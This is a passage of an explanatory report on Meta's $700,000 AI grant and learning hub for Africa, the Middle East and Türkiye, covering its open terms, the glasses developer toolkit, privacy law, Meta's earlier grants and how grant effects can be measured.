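# Meta's $700,000 AI Impact Grant for Startups in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye

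## What Meta announced and which terms are known

The AMET AI Impact Grant is a $700,000 fund for startups and software developers who work with artificial intelligence and wearable devices. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced it in November 2026 and plans to pay the money out from 2027. The fund covers Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Alongside the grant, Meta launched the AMET AI Impact Hub, an online learning platform meant for more than five million people over three years.

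AMET is Meta's abbreviation for Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. One vice president of public policy, Kojo Boakye, covers the whole region. Meta had already used the label for its AMET AI Accelerator. (An accelerator is a fixed-term programme that gives a group of startups training, contacts and often money.) The online magazine SceneNow reported that finalists in that programme came from the seven countries that the new grant covers and from Senegal. The grant therefore covers only part of the AMET region and excludes startups in countries such as Ghana, Morocco and Jordan.

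### The announcement in Istanbul

Meta announced the grant at its AMET AI and Wearables summit, held in Istanbul on 24 and 25 November 2026, according to AfriqueITNews' *Meta débloque 700 000 dollars de subventions pour l'IA en Afrique* (2026). The announcement was probably on the first day, because the Senegalese news site PressAfrik had published Camara's report on it, *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), by the evening of the 24th. *Meta announces entrepreneurship-focused investment plans for Türkiye* (Sırt, 2026), published three days later in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, also places the launch at an Istanbul summit.

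Most of the firm details come from a two-paragraph article in AfriqueITNews. Official rules from Meta would be more authoritative. Camara's report agrees with the AfriqueITNews article on the sum, the countries and the recipients, but their wording differs in places where it matters.

The timing is unclear. AfriqueITNews reports that the fund is planned "for 2027", which suggests a single round within a year, while Camara writes that Meta will roll it out "from" 2027, which could also mean a programme of several years. Spread over three years, $700,000 would come to about $233,000 a year for all seven countries.

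The larger difference is in the grant's purpose. Camara describes it broadly, as support for innovation in AI and connected devices, while AfriqueITNews describes it as support for startups and developers who design products with Meta's own AI tools and connected devices. For example, a Nairobi company that diagnoses crop disease from phone photographs using another firm's model would fit Camara's description but not the one in AfriqueITNews. It is also unclear whether a project must use both AI tools and a wearable device or just one of them, so a team adapting one of Meta's Llama language models for Hausa or Swahili, with no hardware involved, may not know whether it is eligible.

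The devices are mainly Meta's AI glasses, which look much like ordinary glasses and have a camera, microphones and speakers. The wearer can talk to an AI assistant and ask about whatever is in view. In September 2026, Meta also unveiled an audio-only version without a camera, at a time of public concern about people filming women and girls without their consent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Meta launches camera-free AI glasses amid privacy pushback*. Outside developers connect their own apps to the glasses through a software kit called the Wearables Device Access Toolkit.

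### The learning hub

According to AfriqueITNews, the hub has three tracks: AI Academy, AI Literacy and AI for SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises). The names suggest that the first is for people who build software, the second for the general public and the third for small business owners. AfriqueITNews gives no details about course lengths, languages, prices or certificates.

Meta was already using the name AI Academy before the Istanbul summit. Wakoba (2026), in *Meta, This Is Digital Launch AI Academy in Kenya*, reported that Meta launched an academy in Kenya in September 2026 with the African accelerator This Is Digital, for students, developers and startups. A South African academy followed in October, a month before the summit, in partnership with the country's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies. Patel (2026) reported that launch under the headline *Meta launches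 AI Academy SA, offering free training and startup funding*. AfriqueITNews does not connect either academy with the hub, or the October funding with the $700,000. If the hub's academy track includes courses that Meta was already running, then part of the hub is new only in name, and some of its five million learners are people Meta would have taught anyway.

AfriqueITNews writes that Meta aims to train (*former*) more than five million people over three years, while Camara uses the verb *toucher*, to reach. Five million people in three years is about 4,600 a day, and how difficult that is depends on who gets counted. Someone who opens a page and closes it again could count as reached, but training implies at least a finished lesson, and perhaps a skill that somebody has checked. Until Meta explains how it counts, it is safer to assume that the target is to reach more than five million people,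 not to train them.

It is also uncertain who can use the hub. AfriqueITNews links the seven countries to the grant but mentions no country restrictions for the hub. The headline *Meta Announces $700,000 AI Grant and Learning Hub Covering Four African Countries* (Whitehead, 2026) can give the impression that both are limited to the same countries. AfriqueITNews also gives no budget for the hub. The $700,000 is for the grant, so dividing it by five million learners would not give the hub's spending per learner.

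### One fund in several local headlines

News outlets tailored their headlines to their readers. Bizcommunity's *Meta launches R12.2m AI funding initiative covering SA* converts the fund into rand and names only South Africa. R12.2 million is the whole $700,000, at a little over 17 rand to the dollar, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily take it for South Africa's share. The summary below it lists all seven countries. Daily Sabah's headline described the fund as investment plans for Türkiye, and its summary presented Meta as the latest American company to invest in the country, alongside Google and Apple. Whitehead's headline, on the site iAfrica, named the four African countries and omitted the other three.

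PressAfrik is the odd case because its home country, Senegal, is not on the list. Its headline gave the correct number of countries and singled out Nigeria, the only one of the seven in West Africa. AfriqueITNews put "Africa and the Middle East" in its headline and left out Türkiye, where Meta made the announcement.

These outlets all reported the sum correctly, but their South African, Turkish and African totals describe the same $700,000, so adding them together would overstate the fund. An even split would give each country $100,000, or about 1.7 million South African rand. That average is useful only for scale, because AfriqueITNews reported no division by country, and Meta could spend most of the money in one or two countries without contradicting that report.

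### Grant and investment

Daily Sabah also uses the word "investment" loosely, because a grant is money that the recipient does not repay and for which the funder takes no share of the company. An equity investor receives a share in return for money. If an investor pays $100,000 for a tenth of a startup that later sells for $5 million, and nobody else has bought in meanwhile, the investor collects $500,000 from the sale. Had the $100,000 been a grant, the founders would have kept the full $5 million.

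Founders in the region are offered both grants and investment. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) advertised a programme for African founders of AI companies that combines seven months of full-time training with up to $100,000 of pre-seed investment, which is funding for a company at its very beginning. One founding team could thus receive as much in investment from that programme as the AMET grant would provide for an average country.

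Equity also gives the funder a reason to stay interested, because an investor earns nothing unless the company grows. Investors therefore tend to press for growth, make introductions and sometimes interfere. A funder that gives a grant has no such stake, so anything it hopes to gain must come in some other way. That Meta takes no equity through the AMET grant is so far inferred from the name. AfriqueITNews and Camara both use the French word *subvention*, the usual term for support that nobody repays, and AfriqueITNews mentions no shares. A grant agreement would show whether Meta receives any.

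### The terms still open

AfriqueITNews' report contains few of the rules an applicant would need. Meta may have given more to reporters elsewhere in the region, or may be waiting to release them until it invites applications.

| Term | What AfriqueITNews reported | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of awards | Only the total, $700,000 | Whether an award pays for a prototype or for a year's salaries |
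| Split between countries | The seven names, no shares | Whether a Kenyan startup competes with other Kenyans or with the whole group |
| Selection criteria | Work with Meta's AI tools and connected devices | Whether social benefit, commercial promise or technical skill counts most |
| Judges | Nothing | Whether Meta's staff or outsiders choose the winners |
| Deadline | Nothing beyond the year 2027 | How long applicants have to build something worth showing |
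| Ownership of the work | Nothing | Whether winners can sell or license their product freely |
| Duty to use Meta's products | A purpose that points that way, no explicit rule | Whether winners can later move to a rival's model or device |

Meta has published details of this kind for another grant programme, so the gaps are not a sign that it is secretive about them. *Introducing AI Glasses Impact Grants to Advance Wearable Technology for Good* (2026) gave the number and size of the awards open to organisations in the United States, and the application page, *AI Glasses Impact Grants*, added criteria and a closing date. Meta may well publish similar details for the AMET grant.

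The size of the awards is the open term that would most change the character of the fund. Meta could give small grants to many people with an idea or large grants to a few teams. The American awards ran from $25,000 to $200,000. The AMET fund could pay for 28 awards of $25,000, or four per country if Meta shared them out evenly. It could pay for only three awards of $200,000, with $100,000 left over, and at least four of the seven countries would then have no award of that size. If Meta also takes the cost of running the competition out of the $700,000, less money will be left for awards.

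A grant implies that the funder takes no shares in the company, but it doesn't settle who can use the startup's work, which is easy to overlook. The funder can still ask the winner to license its code to the funder, allow the product to appear in the funder's advertising, or publish the work openly. For a two-person startup whose code is its only asset, such a clause could matter more than the difference between $25,000 and $50,000.

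AfriqueITNews describes the grant as being for teams that build with Meta's tools, which comes close to making their use a condition of entry. It is unclear how long that obligation would last. A working demonstration on Meta's glasses would take a startup a few months of engineering, but a commitment to stay with Meta's devices for years would shape the whole business, and founders would be right to ask for much more than $25,000 in return.

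### Judging a grant before it pays

The grant has not paid anyone, so there are no winners to track. A forecast has to rely on other evidence: what Meta's glasses allow an outside app to do, how the company's earlier grants and academies turned out, what researchers found about comparable grants and courses, and how $700,000 compares with what startups in these countries raise.

The studies of other programmes need the most careful reading because judges pick startups that look promising, and these tend to do better than the rest even without a grant. A simple comparison of winners and losers a few years later can't separate the effect of the money from the judges' skill at picking startups. Researchers have two main ways around this. A randomised trial assigns the grant or training by lot, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to it. A regression discontinuity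 compares applicants just above a cut-off score with those just below it, on the reasoning that the two groups are nearly alike except that one got the money.

Meta could make a regression discontinuity study of its grant possible by scoring every application and keeping the scores. But with between three and 28 winners, very few would score close to the cutoff, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

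## What developers can build for Meta's AI glasses

Applicants for the AMET grant may not have to use Meta's glasses, since neither AfriqueITNews nor Camara reports such a condition. The glasses are still the most likely wearable for a funded project, so it is useful to know what outside apps can do with them.

Version 1.0 of the Wearables Device Access Toolkit, the first stable release, began rolling out on 30 September 2026, according to Meta's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Apps built with the toolkit run on the wearer's Android phone or iPhone and process what the glasses' camera and microphones pick up. They don't run on the glasses themselves, as Road to VR's *New Meta Developer Tool Enables Third-parties to Bring Apps* explained.

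### From a printed page to a Swahili voice

Suppose a startup in Mombasa wants to build an app that reads printed Swahili aloud to a blind person. The user first links the app to the glasses by confirming once in Meta AI, the companion app for the glasses. According to Meta's *Integration overview*, the Meta AI app opens again the first time the new app wants to use the camera, and the user can allow this always, allow it once or refuse. Choosing "always" makes sense for a blind user, who would otherwise have to find a button on a phone screen before reading a letter. The app can then start a session, during which it can use the camera, microphones and speakers. Only one session can run at a time, and folding the glasses ends it.

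When the user holds up a letter, the app receives video with far fewer pixels than the camera's 12 megapixels, a figure reported in Auganix's *Meta Launches Developer Preview for Wearables Device Access Toolkit* (2025). According to Meta's documentation for version 1.0, the video stream is at most 720 by 1,280 pixels at up to 30 frames a second. When the Bluetooth link between glasses and phone is slow, the toolkit lowers the resolution and compresses each frame more.

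That is a problem for an app that reads print. If a line of 80 characters exactly fills a frame 720 pixels wide, each character is nine pixels wide before compression. That may be enough for a headline or a large-print notice, but the app probably couldn't read small type on a medicine leaflet. The stream is more useful for aiming. A blind person can't check whether the page is in view, so the app could use the video to tell them to move the paper left or hold it further away.

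The toolkit can also take a still photograph at the camera's full 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, which would give the same line about 38 pixels per character. This function, which the Mombasa team needs most, is in beta. Developers can test it, but Meta doesn't yet let them publish apps that use it.

Once the picture is on the phone, Meta lets developers run the AI model there or on a server, and UploadVR noted that an app could pass the images to another company's model. The link between glasses and phone uses no mobile data, so an app with text recognition and a Swahili voice stored on the phone could read a letter aloud in a village without coverage. A larger model on a server would probably read a crumpled page more accurately, and could answer questions such as how much an electricity bill comes to. But every photograph would use mobile data, and the app would stop working when the signal dropped.

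The phone turns the text into speech, and the glasses play it as Bluetooth headphones would. The developer has to supply the Swahili voice. Playback alone is music quality, but if the app also listens through the standard Bluetooth microphone link, sound in both directions falls to 8 kHz, about the quality of an old telephone call. The voice would therefore sound duller while the app listens for interruptions such as "read that again". The microphones pick up mainly the wearer's voice and suppress other sounds, which helps with spoken commands on a noisy bus.

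### What Meta keeps closed

When Meta announced the toolkit in September 2025, outside apps could not use its assistant's voice commands, Shrivastava reported. Version 1.0 adds one: a wearer can say "Hey Meta, start" and an app's name to open that app, even if it wasn't running. For a blind user, this could matter more than any other function in the toolkit because it removes the need to use the phone screen day to day. Developers need Meta's approval to use the command. It only launches the app, which must process any later speech itself.

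Several other functions are in beta and available only for development and testing:

- speech recognition on the glasses
- motion sensing
- higher-quality sound alongside the video
- reading the wearer's button presses and swipes.

Developers also can't assign their own functions to some gestures. On models without a display, a single tap on the touchpad pauses the session and a long press stops it, so the Mombasa team couldn't use a single tap for "repeat".

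Publishing is the larger obstacle. During the preview, only selected partners could release their work to the public, according to Meta (2025). Version 1.0 is meant for everyone, but Meta still says in its answers to developers that submissions for its own app listings will open "soon". According to its iPhone guide, Apple's App Store would reject an app containing the current toolkit. Developers can meanwhile share an app with invited testers, which is enough to demonstrate it to grant judges or try it with 20 blind users, but not to run a business.

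Once submissions open, Meta alone will decide whether to approve an app, and its developer terms allow it to review each app at least once a year. Developers who accept these terms also give Meta a worldwide licence to test and advertise the app and to use it to improve the toolkit. Meta would have this licence for any grant winner's app built with the toolkit, regardless of what the grant agreement adds about who can use the winner's work.

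Developers also may not use the toolkit for "mission critical, life-saving, or hazardous activities", so the startup could offer its reading app for menus and letters but would take a risk in advertising it as a way to check medicine doses. Developers may not sell data from the glasses, or use it for anything beyond running and improving the service the user asked for, so the startup couldn't fund a free app by selling photographs of Swahili text to companies that train language models.

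### Where Meta sells the glasses

The Mombasa startup has a more basic difficulty, because Kenya is not on Meta's list of supported countries. In late November 2026, Meta's *AI glasses supported countries* included only two of the grant's seven countries, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Both have the Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta models. The Emirates also have Meta Glasses, apparently the cheaper in-house line that *Meta is now designing its own, cheaper AI smart glasses* (Eadicicco, 2026) described in June. The model with a built-in display isn't available in any of the seven.

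Anyone can download the toolkit, but Meta reserves its full capabilities for developers in countries where it supports the glasses. Those capabilities include the Wearables Developer Center, the website where developers set up testing groups and request the voice command. An app also needs an identification number from Meta to register with the glasses outside developer mode, according to Meta's guide to managing projects. Startups in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye can write code and test it on simulated glasses, but they can't take an app much further unless Meta adds their countries to its list of supported countries or makes an exception for grant winners. Customers in those five countries also can't buy the glasses through official channels.

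Requiring applicants to build for the glasses would favour those from two countries. Meta required the toolkit for its largest American grants, but the glasses were already on sale there. In the AMET region, it would make more sense for Meta to accept projects that use only a phone, or to expand to more countries before the first payments in 2027.

Meta's country list doesn't include prices, so American prices are used here as a guide. Notebookcheck listed Ray-Ban Meta glasses at $299 in 2024. The Ray-Ban Meta Audio starts at $349, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta bets big on wearable AI* (2026), but it has no camera, so it could not photograph a letter. Local taxes and import costs may push prices higher.

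Annual GDP per person is roughly $50,000 in the Emirates, $6,000 in South Africa and $2,200 in Kenya. By that measure, $299 is about two days' income in the Emirates, two and a half weeks' in South Africa and seven weeks' in Kenya. Most people take home less than the average, and many blind people have no paid work, so a charity, an employer or a public health service would probably need to buy the glasses for people who use the reading app.

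### Languages

An outside app that brings its own model and voice can work in languages Meta's assistant doesn't support, but for buyers without such an app, what the glasses can do depends on the assistant's languages. Turkish is available through a partner company, even though Meta doesn't sell the glasses in Türkiye. According to Meta's help page on additional languages, using Turkish requires Wi-Fi, questions about what the wearer is looking at may take longer, and the continuous "live AI" mode may be unavailable.

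Live translation has its own list of supported languages. Meta's *How to use live translation on AI glasses* includes Arabic and Turkish, but they require an internet connection. Only English and five other western European languages work offline. Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu are not on the live translation list or among the assistant's additional languages.

Meta's assistant is also a chat service on phones, where it is more widely available than on the glasses. In October 2024, Meta announced that the service would soon open in the Middle East for the first time and add Arabic (Meta, 2024). Notebookcheck's list of launch countries included the United Arab Emirates. This expansion doesn't help Swahili speakers, which is a good argument for funding outside developers, who can add a language to the glasses years before Meta has a commercial reason to.

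### Meta's models and other companies' models

A reading app can use the glasses without using any Meta model. If the grant does favour Meta's AI tools, as AfriqueITNews suggests, the older Llama models are the easiest to adopt. Developers can download them, run them on their own servers and train them further. The licence is free and permits commercial use, with conditions such as displaying "Built with Llama". Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Language is again a weakness, because Llama 4 officially supports Arabic but not Turkish or Swahili. The Mombasa team would have to test the model on Swahili and perhaps train it on more Swahili.

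Muse is Meta's newer AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking a table or ordering groceries. The Jamaica Gleaner reported in September 2026 that Meta was working to bring it to the glasses. Outside developers can't yet rely on Muse as they can on Llama, but Meta offers them a preview of Meta AI Connectors, which let its assistant use a developer's service during a conversation. A user might ask the assistant to read out the latest letter, and the assistant would fetch the text from the startup's service. The startup wouldn't have to build a separate app, but Meta's assistant would conduct the conversation, so the startup would depend on the languages Meta supports. It is less clear whether a developer in Kenya or Egypt can build Muse into their own app, and at what price, so an applicant would need to find out before budgeting for it.

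### Cameras worn in public

A blind person who uses the app at a post office counter will also photograph the clerk. Meta's main safeguard for such bystanders is a small light on the frame that signals when the wearer takes a photo or video. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) describes how the company enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, made it blink and programmed the glasses to stop recording if someone covers it. But on newer models, the light stays off when the wearer uses the camera for Meta's AI features, such as translating a menu. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that was on too often, and promises other protections for those images, such as removing identifying information.

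Meta's solution leaves bystanders unable to tell whether the camera is off or an AI model is analysing them, though its point about habituation is reasonable. Techopedia similarly objects that a recording light reveals little about whether software is examining faces or documents. It also cites a WIRED report that more than 70 organisations had urged Meta to abandon plans for facial recognition on the glasses, arguing that no design change or opt-out could make it acceptable. The retailer Sunglass Hut tells customers that the Ray-Ban and Oakley models have no facial recognition.

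Outside developers must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, updated in September 2026, which bans secret recording, tampering with the light and identifying people by face or voice. Meta can approve exceptions to the identification ban, possibly for accessibility apps. The Mombasa team needs no exception to read letters aloud, but would need one to tell a blind user which friend had just walked in. Many users would want that function, though the friend may not have agreed to be identified.

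National law applies in addition to Meta's rules, and it differs between the two countries where Meta sells the glasses. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act exempts purely personal or household activity, so it probably doesn't cover a wearer who keeps photographs private. But it does cover a startup that receives those photographs on its server. The startup needs a legal basis such as consent, has to meet stricter conditions for health and biometric information, and can send personal data abroad only under certain conditions. A photograph of a letter from a clinic could be subject to all of these rules.

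In the Emirates, the wearer may also be at legal risk. Under the country's 2021 cybercrime law, photographing people without their consent, even in a public place, can be an invasion of privacy punishable by prison or a fine. If an app used the phone itself to read the page and then deleted the picture, the startup would avoid most of the South African obligations, but a wearer in the Emirates could still face a complaint for taking the picture.

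## What Meta's earlier grants and academies did

Meta ran a competition in the United States much like the AMET grant. Its AI Glasses Impact Grants of 2026 funded work with the same glasses, partly through the same toolkit, and Meta published the rules in detail. Applications opened on 21 January and closed on 9 March. On 27 July, Meta (2026) named 30 recipients from nearly 500 applications, a success rate of about 6%. Meta gave the total as "nearly $2 million". *Half of Meta's $1.9 Million Glasses Grant Fund* (Castillo, 2026) gives the exact figure as $1,875,000.

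### Two kinds of American grant

Organisations that already used the glasses could apply for an Accelerator Grant, which was a cash award. Meta gave 15 grants of $25,000 and 10 of $50,000. Applicants had to show how they used the glasses and how more money would extend the work. Meta told applicants that they could enter even if they only recorded video and never used the AI functions.

The other five awards, called Catalyst Grants, were worth $200,000 each and made up more than half the money. They went to developers who would connect an app to the glasses through the toolkit. Applicants needed a mobile app with an established audience, expertise in their field and engineers who could do the work. Castillo concludes that Meta aimed these grants at companies that could bring their existing users to the glasses, never at small organisations with a good idea. The rules support that reading.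 The Mombasa startup, with no app on the market, would have had little chance of a Catalyst Grant even if it had been American.

Several teams of Meta employees scored the applications in stages, and Meta then checked that the winners were eligible. Only organisations incorporated in the United States for more than 12 months could apply, which ruled out new companies and developers working alone. Meta says it looked for demonstrated impact, potential to grow, and relevance to areas where having free hands helps, such as accessibility and workplace safety.

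Eleven of the 30 recipients work in accessibility and independent living, according to Auganix's *Meta Names Grant Recipients for AI Glasses Impact Program in the US* (2026). One is OurLife Labs, a Catalyst winner in California that is developing an assistant for people with early-stage dementia. It guides the wearer through daily routines step by step, and family members and carers can take part. Another Catalyst winner, the farm software company Agerpoint, is building an app that assesses crop health as a farmer walks through the field.

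Easter Seals Greater Houston, a Texas charity, received one of the smaller grants. According to CultureMap Houston's *Meta picks Houston nonprofit for innovative AI Glasses grant* (2026), it is running a pilot to find out whether the glasses make life easier for people with low vision, people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and older people whose memory or thinking is declining.

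It is too early to judge any of these projects. In July, Meta expected the five Catalyst winners to connect their apps to the glasses "later this year", with regular calls to Meta's team. But Meta has not yet opened general submissions for such apps, so a winner could finish on time and have no ordinary way to release its app unless Meta treats it as a selected partner.

### The Llama Impact Grants

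Meta's earlier grants promoted its Llama models. The Llama Impact Grants began in October 2023 and had drawn more than 800 applications from over 90 countries by March 2025, according to JBKlutse's *Meta announces Llama Impact Grant for startups and researchers*. In April 2025, Meta announced the second round's ten recipients, who shared more than $1.5 million, an average of about $150,000.

Two of the ten came from the AMET region. Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* describes Counterfake, a Turkish company that detects counterfeit goods sold online, and FoondaMate, a study assistant that students in Africa and elsewhere use through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Counterfake planned to use its grant to let other companies connect their software to its detection system, and FoondaMate wanted to reach more students.

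The contract for that round, Meta's *Llama 3.1 Impact Grant Program* (2024), is the best available guide to what Meta may ask of AMET grant winners. It capped awards in the open competition at $500,000. Organisations that attended one of Meta's regional events could also compete for separate funding of up to $100,000 per region. Llama had to be a fundamental part of the project, so a team that used it for one minor feature would have scored badly.

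Meta paid each award as a lump sum. The recipient was expected to spend it within a year, send Meta an annual report on the spending and its effect on the community, and make its financial records available on request. Meta could also demand a refund if it decided, at its sole discretion, that the recipient had broken the terms, which is a risk for a small startup that has already spent the money on salaries.

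The contract let recipients own whatever they developed with the grant. In return, they gave Meta a permanent, royalty-free licence to use, copy, distribute and publish it. On its face, this would allow Meta to publish code that a startup hoped to sell. Meta could also use the winners' names and logos in its marketing without asking. The AMET grant's terms may be milder, but founders should check for these clauses before they sign.

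### Smaller sums for African startups

In March 2025, Meta opened a version of the Llama grant for startups and researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa, in partnership with Data Science Africa. Unlike the global competition, it was open to individuals as well as organisations. The judges looked for a convincing use of Llama, a path to many users, a capable team, ethical development and a realistic budget.

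Data Science Africa (2025) received more than 1,000 applications and announced five winners, who got $20,000 each and technical mentoring. Fewer than 1 in 200 applicants succeeded, and the five awards together cost less than one average award in the global round. The winners, whom ITWeb's *SA start-ups among Meta’s Llama Impact Grant recipients* (2025) reported in September 2025, were:

- Vambo AI in South Africa, which offers translation, transcription and search in more than 60 African languages
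- PropelMapper in South Africa, which makes tools for agricultural advisers, including podcasts tailored to individual farmers
- Radease in Nigeria, which gives sellers in local medicine shops reliable health information through WhatsApp
- TeenApp in Uganda, a university project for sexual health education
- Easy Read Africa in Rwanda, which simplifies documents for people with learning difficulties.

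Teams like the last two could not apply for the AMET grant, because it excludes Uganda and Rwanda. None of the five descriptions mentions a wearable device, although Easy Read Africa's work, which includes reading text aloud, would suit the glasses.

Meta also ran the Llama Impact Accelerator in Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa in 2025, working with government bodies in each country. More than 1,400 startups applied for 40 places, according to IT-Online (2025). The selected startups received six weeks of business coaching and technical workshops, some with Meta's engineers. At the end, three startups in each country won prizes of $25,000, $15,000 and $10,000.

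The prize money totaled $200,000, as TechMoran's *Meta Llama Impact Accelerator Injects $200,000 into 12 African AI Startups* (2025) reported. Some other reports gave a "combined" $50,000, which was the amount for one country. The four national winners went on to compete in Dubai for up to $100,000 more.

When Meta launched the accelerator, it promised the winning teams six months of further support (*Accelerating Open-Source Innovation Across Sub-Saharan Africa*, 2025). By the end, according to IT-Online, all the participating startups were to get it, including the 28 that won no money.

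### What became of the grantees

Neural Labs Africa is the easiest African winner to trace. The Kenyan company develops software that helps doctors interpret medical scans, including remotely. It came third in Kenya in the 2025 accelerator and won $10,000. In October 2026, it won another $5,000 from Meta at a pitch contest in Nairobi (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Tele-Radiology and Accessibility Startups Win Meta AI Academy Pitchathon*).

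A year after its first prize, the company was still in business and working on the same problem, which many young startups don't manage. But the second contest was for early-stage ventures, and Wakoba (2026) noted in *Meta Backs 10 Kenyan AI Startups With $10,000 Funding Pool* that the organisers had disclosed no revenue, customer numbers or scale of use for any of the ten finalists. The second prize shows that another panel of judges liked the company, but not how many hospitals use its software.

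Jacaranda Health won an award in the first round of Llama grants. It runs PROMPTS, a text-message service that helps pregnant women and new mothers find care. TechEconomy reported at the time that Jacaranda aimed to expand the service across Kenya, Ghana and Eswatini. When Meta advertised its next African grant in March 2025, JBKlutse's article described the same aim in almost the same words. It did the same for Digital Green, an organisation developing a chatbot that gives small farmers advice in languages including Swahili and Kikuyu. Both may have made good progress by then, but the article reported only their aims.

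### Academies in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye

In 2026, Meta's programmes in the region shifted towards training and offered smaller cash prizes. AI Academy Nigeria, the first of the three African academies, began in August with skills courses, a pitch contest and a bootcamp for developers, according to The Guardian Nigeria. Ten startups were to pitch at the technology fair GITEX Nigeria on 3 September, and two would win $5,000 each, ITEdgeNews reported.

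AI Academy Kenya held its contest in Nairobi on 16 October, also with ten startups and two prizes of $5,000. The winners were Neural Labs Africa and Me-Nasoma, which turns text into speech in local Kenyan languages. Me-Nasoma is therefore already working on a central part of what the Mombasa startup would need for its reading app. Both winners were also to receive advertising credits from Meta and an invitation to pitch at the Istanbul summit where Meta announced the AMET grant. The judging panel included a Meta manager responsible for AI and wearables programmes, a Kenyan government official and a university lecturer, so people outside Meta had a say in the decision, unlike in the American competition.

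AI Academy South Africa offered two startups R82,293 each, roughly $5,000, and a trip to the same summit, according to *AI Academy looks to build on SA's AI talent* (Gibson, 2026). Applicants had to use Meta's AI technologies and have either a working prototype or a clear idea of the product. This is a much lower bar than for Meta's Catalyst Grants, which required an established audience. The South African programme also has a free eight-week online masterclass, taught live, that runs from the basics of AI to building applications with Meta's models. Enrolment is open until January 2027. Someone who began on 20 October, when Gibson's article appeared, would finish in mid-December, so there can't be much to report about graduates yet.

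Meta's partner in Türkiye is Yıldız Technical University in Istanbul. Donanım Günlüğü's *AI Builders Türkiye Meta ve Yıldız Teknik Üniversitesi, 1* (2026) reported the launch on 28 July of AI Builders Türkiye, a skills programme with a hackathon (a short contest in which teams build working software). The programme is meant for more than 500 developers and students, according to Tamindir's *Meta ve Yıldız Teknik Üniversitesi, Türkiye’nin Yeni Yapay Zekâ Geliştiricilerini Yetiştirecek*.

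One of its events gives teams 36 hours to turn an idea into a startup. According to YTU Startup House's event page, *Founders Create*, teams use AI and Meta's products to design a brand, set up its channels and plan how to reach customers. The organisers score how well teams build with AI under time pressure. Participants would probably learn as much about marketing on Instagram as about software.

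These programmes are much smaller than what Meta announced in Istanbul. The three African pitch contests offered about $30,000 between them, so the AMET grant is more than 20 times as large. To reach five million people, the hub would need 10,000 times as many participants as AI Builders Türkiye. Live teaching and weekend contests can't grow that much in three years, so most of the hub's learners will probably have recorded or automated lessons. We could therefore infer little about the hub from the academies' results, even if they were good.

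### How many awards $700,000 could fund

The American award sizes don't bind the new fund, and Meta's African programmes have used much smaller ones. If Meta spent the full $700,000 on awards of a single size, its earlier programmes suggest these possibilities:

| Size of each award | Where Meta has used it | Number of awards | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Pitch contests in Nigeria and Kenya | 140 | None |
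| $20,000 | Llama grant for Sub-Saharan Africa | 35 | None |
| $25,000 | Smaller American glasses grants, first prizes in the African accelerator | 28 | None |
| $50,000 | Larger Accelerator Grants in the United States | 14 | None |
| $200,000 | Catalyst Grants in the United States | 3 | $100,000 |

Meta could also mix the sizes, as it did in the United States. Two awards of $200,000, four of $50,000 and four of $25,000 would total $700,000. This would roughly match the American split, with a little over half the money going to app developers, but only ten teams in seven countries would win awards.

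Meta's record in Africa suggests awards closer to $25,000 than to $200,000. Apart from the Dubai final, $25,000 was the largest prize in the African programmes described here. But a project with wearables costs more than a chatbot, because the team has to buy devices and test them with people, and Meta may take that into account. The size of the awards also affects an applicant's chances. If 1,000 startups applied, about as many as applied for the Sub-Saharan Llama grant, about 1 in 36 would win with 28 awards of $25,000, compared with about 1 in 333 with three larger awards.

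### Counts, company stories and results

Meta has mostly published counts of applications, winners, countries and dollars for these programmes. There is little reason to doubt these figures, and the large number of applicants shows that many African founders want this kind of support. But the number of winners measures how much support Meta gave, not whether the winning businesses survived.

Meta's announcements also reported that four million students used FoondaMate and that Immerse, a language-learning company and Catalyst winner, had more than 200,000 learners. The companies already had these users when Meta announced the awards. The grants can't have produced them, so the figures are better evidence of how Meta chooses winners than of the grants' effects.

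A measured result would compare something before and after the grant, such as a startup's revenue, staff or active users, or a student's test score. Meta should have some of this information, because the Llama contract required annual reports. The reports would be useful if Meta released them, though recipients may want to apply for more funding and so have a reason to describe their results favorably.

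None of these grants or academies appears to have been independently evaluated. The Easter Seals pilot in Houston comes closest, since it is meant to produce evidence, but Meta is paying for it, and it tests whether the glasses help disabled people, not whether the grant helped the charity.

Even a good before-and-after figure would not show whether a grant caused the change. Meta's January 2026 announcement of the American grants featured Agerpoint as an example of a company using the glasses well, and in July Agerpoint won $200,000. If thousands of farmers use its app in 2027, the grant may have made that possible, or the company might have reached them without it. Similarly, Neural Labs Africa's first prize may have kept it going long enough to win the second, or both panels may simply have recognised a good team.

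Comparing grant winners with losers can be very misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 startups apply for five grants, and 100 of them are strong. Without a grant, 70% of the strong startups would still be in business after three years, but only 20% of the others would. The judges choose five strong ones. If the grant has no effect, the winners' expected survival rate is still 70%, while the losers' is about 25%, because most of them were weak to begin with. A press release could still truthfully report that winners were almost three times as likely to survive.

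Meta could make a fairer comparison by following all 40 startups in the African accelerator for a few years. All of them had the same training, but only 12 won money, so this would at least separate the effect of the prizes from that of the training. Some of the bias would remain, because the judges presumably gave the prizes to the best startups. Meta could also run a regression discontinuity study if it kept the scores of the nearly 500 American applications, but with only 30 winners, the study could detect only a very large effect.

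## What studies of startup grants found

Meta's competitions have had too few winners to show what a grant does for a startup. Nigeria's government ran a much larger one in 2011, a business plan competition called YouWiN! (Youth Enterprise With Innovation in Nigeria). It gave money to 1,200 people and chose more than half of them by lottery. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, compared the lottery's winners with its losers over five years.

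### Nigeria's lottery

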